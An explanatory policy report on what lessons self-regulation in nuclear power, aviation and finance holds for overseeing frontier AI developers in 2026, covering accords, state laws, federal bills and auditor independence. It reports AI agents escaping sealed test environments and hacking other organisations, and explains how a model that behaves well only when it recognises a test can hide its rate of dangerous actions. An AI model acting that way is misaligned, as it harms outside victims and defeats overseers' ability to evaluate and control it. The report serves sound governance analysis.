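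Companies are less likely to hide problems or skimp on safety when they face surprise inspections and fines, and when their inspectors are paid independently. Finding dangers that nobody has noticed takes research, tougher stress tests and second opinions. When a known danger hasn't been reported to the right people, employees need a direct channel to the regulator and companies need to hear about one another's near misses. INPO removes the plant's name before sharing lessons from near misses with the rest of the industry.

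These remedies can conflict, because a company that expects a fine for every mistake has a reason to stop reporting them. The FAA learned about most of Boeing's recorded violations from Boeing, so it could lose much of its information if it punished everything the company admitted.

### The limits of comparing cases

Seven cases are too few to tell which of the six features explain the stronger records. Even if each feature were only present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations. The cases are also well known largely because of disasters and scandals, so we can't use them to estimate how often delegation goes wrong. The sample may leave out successes that drew no attention and failures that nobody investigated.

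Nash observes that trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought unsafe, so the industries with codes weren't typical. An industry that adopts a code when it is at its worst may well improve afterwards even without the code.

Judgments of a scheme can also change. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called the FAA's use of engineers employed by companies like Boeing a good example of "sharing" experts. It noted that major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though airlines were making at least ten times as many flights. The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX came less than eight years after the commission's report. The commission was describing the older system of individual designees, but its mistake still shows the risk of judging a scheme by a long run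 without disaster.

Public regulation often changed at the same time as the private scheme. *After Three Mile Island*, in The Nation, reports that the NRC hired 146 inspectors after the accident and set up a stricter training programme for them. Comparisons with other countries might help isolate INPO's effect. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) found that American nuclear plants were substantially more reliable than those in other highly developed economies, including some that had opened their electricity markets earlier and more fully. INPO may be one reason, but the regulators and power companies also differed, and a reliable plant isn't necessarily safe.

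Direct regulation also fails. Nichols and Wildavsky warn in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each safety device added to a nuclear plant interacts with the rest of it and can create a new hazard. MCAS was a similar case in aviation, because Boeing made it more powerful to meet the FAA's requirements on behaviour near a stall.

A fair comparison is therefore between a private scheme and the regulator that would have replaced it. For the MAX, that regulator was an FAA office with 24 engineers for all of Boeing's airliners. The parent companies of the five investment banks would otherwise have had no American supervisor, so the SEC's weak programme may still have been better than nothing.

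### Which explanations survive

The best-supported explanation is that checkers report more honestly when the firm they check doesn't choose, pay or supervise them. A large experiment supports this, and the evidence from banks is consistent with it. But honest reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them.

Unavoidable penalties and a capable regulator probably matter too, especially together, as Peach Bottom suggests. This conclusion deserves only moderate confidence, because it depends on a few case histories in which many other things were happening.

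Countable outcomes clearly help outsiders tell whether a scheme is working, but the chemical industry's emissions show that they aren't enough to make it work. A shared fate explains why an industry starts a scheme better than it explains how well the scheme performs. The weakest explanation is that success requires a few firms that don't compete. The coal ash scheme went badly under that condition, and nuclear safety didn't visibly worsen without it.

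It also seems to matter whether private checks replace the state's or add to them. INPO's inspections supplemented the NRC's, whereas the FAA and bank supervisors relied on work that Boeing and the banks did for them. Adding a private scheme to existing law doesn't guarantee results, as Responsible Care's record on emissions shows. But if the private scheme fails, the state still has its own inspectors.

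## Who checks frontier AI developers in late 2026

No American official has to approve a frontier AI model before its developer releases it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a scheme that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licences or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Apart from their own policies, developers are subject to the White House accord, a few state laws and the European Union's AI Act.

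### The companies' own rules

The leading developers use the simplest form of self-regulation, in which each company writes its own safety policy, called a safety framework. The framework typically lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. The company designs the tests, runs most of them and decides whether a model has passed. Outside evaluators sometimes take part, but the company invites them and decides how much they can see.

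A company can also change its framework when it likes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It did not need any regulator or association to agree to the change. Such a pledge is hard to keep because a developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and removes only its own share of the danger.

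The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in July 2023, resembles the trade associations behind industry codes. Its members share research and information about threats, but it has no inspectors and can't stop a member from releasing a model.

### Models that got out of their tests

Developers test how well a model can hack by giving it targets inside a computer environment that is meant to be sealed off. In 2026, models from three developers got out of these environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond the test environment.

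The best-known case occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report in late August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports the same day.

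Anthropic disclosed its first three cases on 30 July, although the tests dated back to April, and disclosed the fourth in September. The companies deserve credit for these disclosures, but the public mostly learned about the incidents when a victim or a developer decided to report them. It's hard to estimate how many other incidents there have been.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the warnings stayed inside the company, as those about MCAS did at Boeing.

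### The White House accord

The *Times* published its report on 29 September, the day that Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text is one page long, and its signatories promise four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
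2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out, so the promises of an auditor and a board committee matter more. But each company finds its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

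The accord most resembles an industry code, but it has no association that could expel a member. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House and the companies agreed on some dates on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has to settle the standards for the controls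 the auditor is to assess.

Speaking about AI audits in general at a conference on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure and which standards it would apply (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

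The signatories have promised to meet regularly and agree on common standards, which could fill this gap. But Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued developers, alleging that they coordinated to "pace" AI development. The accord does not protect the companies from such lawsuits.

The accord might still have legal effect. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. If a model causes damage, for example, a court might ask why its developer had no outside auditor when its competitors had promised to hire one. That would give companies a reason to keep the promise, but only after someone had been harmed and had filed a lawsuit.

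The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" for Congress to turn the commitments into law. In October Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by four senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### What state and European law adds

Since January 2026, California's transparency act, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This comes close to self-assessment under a supervisor, but the state doesn't approve a developer's method in advance, as bank supervisors do, and the act doesn't require an outside audit.

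As passed in 2025, California's act treats losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer whose model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not have to report the break-in.

In October 2026 California added two laws on private verifiers, SB 813 and AB 1405. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the new laws create a validation process for AI auditors. Validation should help buyers avoid incompetent auditors, but if developers choose among the validated auditors, they can still pick the most lenient.

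New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois goes further and will require safety audits from 2028.

These laws may not last in their present form. Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Congress could also override them.

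The EU's AI Act treats AI systems for sensitive uses separately from the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. Providers of many "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assess their own systems and declare that these meet the rules. Governments delegate certification of some other products, including certain medical devices, to approved private bodies. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

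In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, reduce any "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The developers do most of the assessment themselves, but the Commission can also evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it in the EU, and fine a developer that refuses. California's transparency act doesn't give any regulator these powers.

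### How Washington stopped a model

In the summer of 2026, the US government shut down a frontier model without a law written for the purpose. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 after its release. The White House then applied similar pressure to OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations.

This shows that the government can act fast when it wants to. But a developer can't prepare for a test that officials improvise, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the danger has passed or the company has merely negotiated well. Thomas thinks neither the developers nor the government believes this approach is working. Several of the federal proposals would replace it with a permanent arrangement.

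### Proposals for a FINRA for AI

In April, Thomas proposed a body like FINRA for AI. In June, Google published a similar plan for a body it calls a "FARO". The next month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and told Axios he wanted it operating before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal.

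The White House has since chosen the much lighter accord, and in early December no such body exists.

Under these proposals, an industry body would generally set standards that a model must meet before its developer deploys it. But Thomas finds that they don't explain who would check compliance, or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding or ignored it. He also sees a problem with the Treasury-backed plan's choice of the SEC as supervisor. The SEC has more experience than any other agency in overseeing such bodies, but it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

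Thomas would instead build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates models. Every company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join the industry body. This successor to CAISI would decide when to change the threshold, because existing members might set it to suit themselves. In its policy paper, OpenAI also favours building on CAISI.

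The body's technical staff would draft the rules, and its board would vote on them. The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the independent and the industry governors, so the developers could block someone they considered ignorant of the industry but couldn't install an ally on their own. Every rule would also need the agency's approval. If the agency asked for a rule on a particular danger and the body didn't respond adequately by a deadline, the agency could write its own. FERC lacked this power while NERC spent years on a cold-weather standard.

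Separate enforcement staff would audit developers, from how they select training data to how they monitor a model after release. A model would have to pass safety tests even if the developer wanted to use it only internally. Thomas expects each expert to cost about $1 million a year. A charge on companies that provide computing power would pay for these staff, and those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers. No developer could then threaten to take its money elsewhere, as a plant in Gujarat could before the experiment.

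A model that failed the tests couldn't be deployed, and the agency could suspend a released model for a major violation. The developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency, and finally to a federal court.

Each company would also name safety officers, who could contact the body's board directly. They might need a licence from the body to sign off on a safety test. An officer fired for refusing to sign would keep the licence, which could make refusing easier.

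All this needs an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that, until one passes, the president use the Defense Production Act, which allows some voluntary agreements between competitors, to sponsor a provisional body protected from antitrust lawsuits. The government could then buy AI only from developers that follow the body's standards. Developers could still refuse to join, but they would lose federal customers.

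### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

Anthropic also published a federal framework in June. Its white paper would cover companies based on their financial size, and its draft bill relies on registered evaluators rather than an industry body like FINRA.

Outside verifiers are also central to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of duties:

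| Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents |
| Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Write and follow a safety framework, and have an independent audit every year |
| Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

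A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, license the verifiers and oversee them. The verifiers would check whether a developer follows its own framework and judge whether the framework reduces the risk of a catastrophe to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This definition leaves much to judgement, because two honest verifiers could disagree about the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, and nobody can settle the question by counting past cases.

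The bill gives verifiers considerable access, including to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that finds an imminent risk of catastrophe must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Boeing's representatives had no such duty when they knew about the simulator result. But the duty starts only once the verifier decides that the risk is imminent, and the developer that hired the verifier would much prefer that it decide otherwise.

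The licence provides some protection against this. In the bill's June draft, a verifier could lose its licence for a material failure of independence, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The same draft protected verifiers from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, so a lenient verifier would have had little to fear besides losing its licence. The July bill also requires the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. These reports could reveal a pattern of leniency, though probably only after some models had passed lenient audits.

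The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, it could go to court. A developer that broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would prevent some improvised interventions like those of that summer.

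The threshold for an order is high. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The Secretary therefore might not be able to stop a model that had broken into one company and done modest damage, though the developer might still have to report the incident.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the government to do the checking itself. Under their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30. MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer says that private testers lack the capacity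 and security clearances to replace government reviews.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who picks and pays the checker | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Hassabis and the Treasury-backed plan | An industry body under a federal agency | Unsettled, though Hassabis wants industry to fund the body | Unsettled, though models would have to meet the body's standards |
| Thomas | The industry body, with the agency's approval | The body employs the examiners, and a charge on computing providers pays them | The body before release, the agency afterwards |
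| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements, and developers write their own frameworks | The largest developers retain a licensed verifier of their choice | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, with the NSA and others | The NSA does the review | The government, unless it misses its deadline |

### After the November elections

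*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Their Senate majority is short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

Trahan released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The July version, aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The new outline would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal act does. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These changes would not affect who picks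 the verifier.

Obernolte hasn't signed on to the revision, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She hasn't released the full text. The current Congress ends in early January, so she will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

Some members of Congress want much stronger powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress creates a federal safety agency. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.

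A federal law may be more than a year away. At the 1 December conference, Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, hoped for new momentum but didn't expect Trump to sign a bill within a year. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law in that time either. He plans to reintroduce his own bill, which would require developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Keith reports that Utah's lawmakers are also considering whether to require audits, and how to prevent a conflict of interest if companies choose and pay their own auditors.

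## Which results carry over to frontier AI

Whether an AI version of FINRA or INPO would work depends partly on how closely AI developers resemble stockbrokers or nuclear utilities. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is fairly optimistic. It draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argues that voluntary schemes can reduce AI risks by using the developers' own expertise and resources. But the state licenses aircraft and reactors, which may be part of why voluntary schemes worked in those industries, and no American agency licenses AI models.

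*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. Critics of such comparisons object that AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect, and is developing fast and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, since it can show that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. AI may share the feature that made one policy work but lack the feature that another needed, so it makes sense to check each policy separately.

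### Would one accident hurt every developer?

An accident at one AI developer could hurt its rivals by turning the public and the government against the whole industry, or help them by sending them the developer's customers. Trout describes both an "AI Three Mile Island" that would damage the industry's collective reputation and an existential race for market share. The nuclear utilities of 1979 had much less to gain from another utility's accident, because most customers couldn't buy electricity from anyone else.

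Customers switching to rivals changes the incentives in the earlier example of five firms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an accident costs the firm responsible $200 million in business, which its four rivals gain in equal shares. Stricter laws then cost all five firms $30 million each. The firm responsible loses $230 million, but each rival ends up $20 million better off. If the firm has a 10% chance of an accident each year, preventing it saves an expected $23 million, so the firm would pay $12 million for safety unprompted. But its rivals would have no financial reason to inspect it or warn it of a danger. If the new laws cost each firm $100 million instead, each rival would lose $50 million and would want to prevent the accident.

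Trout finds that market forces already discourage accidents that hurt a product's buyers but do much less to prevent catastrophes that hurt other people. A coding assistant that deletes its customers' files will lose customers, but a model that helps a stranger build a weapon may have worked well for its other customers. Such a catastrophe would probably bring harsh laws for every developer, so shared fate is strongest for the accidents that an INPO for AI would most need to prevent. But executives have to believe this before a disaster happens. The utilities didn't act on it until Three Mile Island, and Trout counts overconfidence among the AI industry's problems.

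In 2026, the White House pressured OpenAI soon after the government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5, which is some evidence that one developer's political trouble spreads to others. But both restrictions were short-lived, so the episode gave developers only a weak reason to police one another.

Finance suggests that a shared fate may not be enough to make an industry regulate itself. The 2008 crisis threatened most large banks at once, yet the law review article *Wall Street as Community of Fate* still described industry-wide self-regulation as an "overlooked" way to control such risks and argued for a fundamentally new system to provide it.

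### Racing, and agreeing to slow down

According to Thomas, a developer that spends more on safety takes longer to release its models, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its computing power. He reports that OpenAI responded to this pressure by shortening its testing of models before release.

American reactors didn't become visibly less safe when competitive companies bought them, but this result probably doesn't carry over to frontier AI. An unexpected shutdown costs a reactor's owner money the same day, so the owner profits from many of the precautions that also protect the public. Another month of testing delays an AI developer's income, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Hatz describes a theoretical model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. In that model,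 spending on safety can even increase the risk, because it encourages companies to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Developers could avoid racing each other by all agreeing to delay new models, but antitrust law makes this risky. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* expects industry self-regulation to become a main form of American AI governance in the near term, and calls antitrust the central legal limit on it. The Nasdaq dealers' convention shows why such agreements raise antitrust concerns. It kept spreads wide at investors' expense, and an agreement to delay new models could similarly protect the leading companies from a cheaper newcomer. Sharing warnings about hackers would probably be easier to defend, because it doesn't keep any product off the market.

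An act of Congress could remove this obstacle. Thomas points out that FINRA's members compete fiercely and still follow common rules, because Congress gave the arrangement a legal basis. This is good evidence that competitors can follow common rules, though not that they will write good ones. Thomas also expects competition to help with enforcement, because each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one of them should always want the body to enforce it. But the NASD's campaign against firms that used its small-order system shows how members can misuse enforcement against their competitors.

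Competition also makes it harder to share lessons from accidents. Even City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which favours self-regulation, describes the AI industry as "wired for competition, not collaboration". INPO removes a plant's name before it tells the others what went wrong, but Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, who could often guess which company a report described. Explaining how a model got out of its test environment might also reveal how the company trained it. Hatz cites Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

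### Counting small failures

AI developers can produce far more test results than a nuclear plant produces scrams (emergency shutdowns), but the results are harder to interpret. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being informative once most models score near the maximum, and developers often don't report how uncertain their results are. A certificate may also be wrong after the system changes. A utility could compare a reactor's scrams with its record from five years earlier, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times in that period.

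Suppose a developer gives a model 3,000 tests and never sees it do anything dangerous. If the model acted dangerously in one task out of 1,000, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests (0.999^3000), so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower.

But suppose the model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in them. The developer can then learn how it behaves in real use only from the other 300 of the 3,000 tests. A model that acted dangerously in one real task out of 100 would have the same 5% chance of a clean record (0.99^300). The developer would underestimate how often the model might act dangerously by a factor of ten, and couldn't detect the mistake from the test results. If the model recognised every test, running more of them wouldn't help.

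A bad test result would still be informative. According to the abstract of Frazier's paper on Legal Theory Blog, British government testing has documented how frontier models may pursue long-term goals through unsanctioned behaviour. Regulators should take such findings seriously and put less weight on a clean record. They could also look for evidence outside the tests by checking samples of what a model does in ordinary use, which is probably the closest equivalent to the unannounced readings a second team took in Gujarat.

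The cases in which models escaped their test environments are AI's closest equivalent to reactor scrams, since most of these failures stopped short of disaster. Aviation learns from such events through a reporting system. According to Gizmodo, anyone who works in aviation can report a safety problem anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the reports for patterns that might lead to an accident. American airline passengers now have less than a 1 in 98 million risk of dying on board, but many other things made flying safer, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the reports.

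AI developers could adopt the same practice if they agreed on what to count, such as how many times per million tasks a model tries to reach the internet from a sealed test. A falling count would be encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence of safety than a fall in emergency reactor shutdowns. Engineers know a good deal about how a stuck valve can lead to a meltdown, but nobody has a similarly well-tested account of how a model's small escapes might lead to a catastrophe.

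### Who could check the checkers?

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. This result probably carries over to frontier AI best, because it depends on how people respond to pay. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy see the same danger in AI companies funding their own evaluators, and compare it with the credit ratings that bond issuers bought before 2008. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would accept only money from outside the industry for the work of defining what counts as safe.

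But auditors in Gujarat were measuring something with a right answer, and a second team could check a smoke reading by repeating it. In frontier AI, two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a virus. Paying evaluators independently of the developer would remove their reason to flatter it, but would not make them better at evaluating models.

Evaluators also need access to the models. Companies currently grant it under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. An evaluator who annoys a developer may therefore not see its next model. A law could fix this fairly easily, but the shortage of people who can test these models properly would be harder to fix. Those people increasingly work for private companies.

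Frazier regards this shortage and the slowness of government as part of a serious argument for relying on private experts, but he calls the argument "incomplete" because earlier schemes of this kind failed in recurring ways. In a recent example, Fortune (2026) reports that FINRA labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms in public records that it thought should have had the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it isn't neutral, but a count of zero is hard to explain if the label was meant to warn investors.

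Graham Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The financial cases mostly support him, since the NASD ignored the pricing convention until outsiders exposed it, and the banks' estimates needed a supervisor willing to challenge them. But the SEC was also slow to stop Stanford, so public oversight needs competent and determined officials as well as legal powers.

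*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls on Congress to create a new expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection. Such an agency wouldn't depend on the industry, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory let an agency pay market salaries and write rules quickly, but replies that it has never given a direct regulator this combination of freedoms and has repeatedly given it to SROs. He also argues that a private board is now better protected from politics than an agency, since the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. That protection would also make it harder for a new government to correct a board that had become too lenient.

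The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that a private regulator would stay private. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas said the government would let the exchanges lead but keep a shotgun "behind the door". Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers over the exchanges in 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short. An AI regulator that could keep a company's model off the market would need close government supervision to satisfy the Constitution, and that supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation is meant to avoid.

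Cato proposes small private evaluators, each overseen by an agency with expertise in the subject. The evaluator for hacking, for example, would answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and the evaluator for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. Private bodies would handle research and testing, but the government would either keep the power to block a model or promptly review any private decision to block one. This division of powers is sensible, but splitting supervision among agencies could cause problems. The Stanford and Madoff frauds survived partly because two regulators each missed what the other knew, and one general-purpose model could fall under all of these evaluators. An official who understands viruses may also not know how to test what information a model can provide about them.

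### Staying outside

A law could stop American developers from leaving a scheme, just as brokers can't leave FINRA, but foreign developers are a much harder problem. Thomas would forbid cloud companies to offer a foreign model until the industry body had certified it. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, he would let American businesses use only those on a government register, and would make each business attest that it hadn't weakened the model's safeguards.

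Thomas admits that a determined person could get around these rules, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That argument is reasonable for everyday harms. But someone who wants to build a weapon is likely to be determined, and a hacker can attack an American hospital from a country where none of the rules apply. INPO could include every company that ran a commercial reactor in the United States because nobody can copy a reactor or run one in secret. No AI scheme can expect such complete coverage, although it could still stop American developers from undercutting one another on safety.

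Other countries might eventually join, each testing its own companies' models and accepting the others' approvals. Frazier thinks other nations may accept an independent system of evaluation more readily than one run solely by the American government, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body. Both could be right, since allies may distrust the industry body but distrust the American government even more.

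Insurance made it expensive for a utility to leave INPO, and Trout wants to create the same pressure on AI developers. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Developers that share one another's losses have a reason to monitor one another, even when they compete for customers. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy this cover. The law would also have to stop a developer from insuring itself through a company it owns. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it didn't fund his research.

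Thomas is more sceptical. The whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, whereas airlines insure a single aircraft for $750 million to $2 billion. Cyber insurers also took decades to make their customers safer, because information about the risk was secret and soon out of date. They eventually succeeded by requiring familiar precautions, such as prompt software updates. An AI insurer could probably do the same for developers that neglect known precautions. It would be much less useful against an unrecognised danger, because it wouldn't know which precautions to require.

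### A safety team and Boeing's representatives

AI developers pay the safety teams that judge their products, just as Boeing paid its representatives. Some of those representatives saw the danger, but the FAA never heard about it. Boeing had a deadline, and its employees had no duty to tell anyone outside the company. This result probably carries over to AI, because neither condition is peculiar to aircraft.

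Congress's reforms carry over less easily. They protect people who act for the FAA, whereas an AI safety team acts only for its employer, and no agency approves its members or expects to hear from them. Thomas proposes licensed safety officers, who would fill part of this gap. Under his proposal, they would form a standing committee across the companies, modelled on a technical committee at NERC. If a manager called an officer's concern exaggerated, the officer could then ask people at other companies whether they shared it.

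AI safety staff also have skills that rival companies want, so they can probably resign more easily than most Boeing engineers could. Thomas mentions a series of prominent resignations over safety. A resignation can alert the public, but the company also loses someone who was willing to object.

Boeing's representatives had to apply the FAA's rules, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework and can loosen it. Even an independent safety team might therefore have to approve a dangerous model because it met the company's latest standard. Protecting the team's independence would do little good unless someone outside the company controlled the standard.

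### A developer's risk estimates and a bank's models

A bank that estimated a lower chance of default could hold less capital, much as a developer that judges its model to be below a danger threshold can avoid the cost of extra safeguards or a delay. The banks' bias toward low estimates probably carries over. If it does, developers that are short of money or behind their rivals should understate the danger most. Nobody seems to have measured this yet. Some developers may instead be tempted to overstate what their models can do, since investors like to hear that a model is powerful.

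Developers may understate risk most when a model is near a threshold. A bank saves a little capital each time it lowers its risk estimate, but a developer gains mainly when a lower estimate keeps a model just below a threshold. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found that banks' reporting changed around the point where the penalty for bad estimates jumped. A supervisor with little time should examine most closely the models that narrowly pass.

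Most of the methods that exposed the banks won't work for AI. Researchers could compare the banks' estimated defaults with real ones, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. However, Plosser and Santos also compared several banks' estimates for the same borrower, and a regulator could copy this by having several developers and outside evaluators assess the same model with the same access. If companies consistently rated their own models as safer than everyone else did, the regulator would have evidence of bias without waiting for a disaster. Developers would resist showing unreleased models to rivals, so the regulator might have to start with models already on the market.

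The leverage ratio may be the most useful idea to borrow from bank regulation, because it doesn't depend on banks' own estimates of risk. The equivalent for AI would be to require basic safeguards for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever the developer's test results. Computing power is an imprecise measure of what a model can do, as Thomas admits, but a developer can't reduce it by choosing an easier test.

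Such safeguards may not last. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), based on a working paper for the OECD, compares today's digital regulation with finance. It describes regulators repeatedly tightening rules and then loosening them, as American regulators have done with the leverage ratio.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the counter-terrorism forum

Microsoft and Google helped found both the Frontier Model Forum and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the latter through YouTube in Google's case. Both organisations share information and leave each member to decide what to do with it. The law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, says companies adopt voluntary governance partly to "stave off" government intervention. GIFCT's founders faced the threat of such intervention in 2017.

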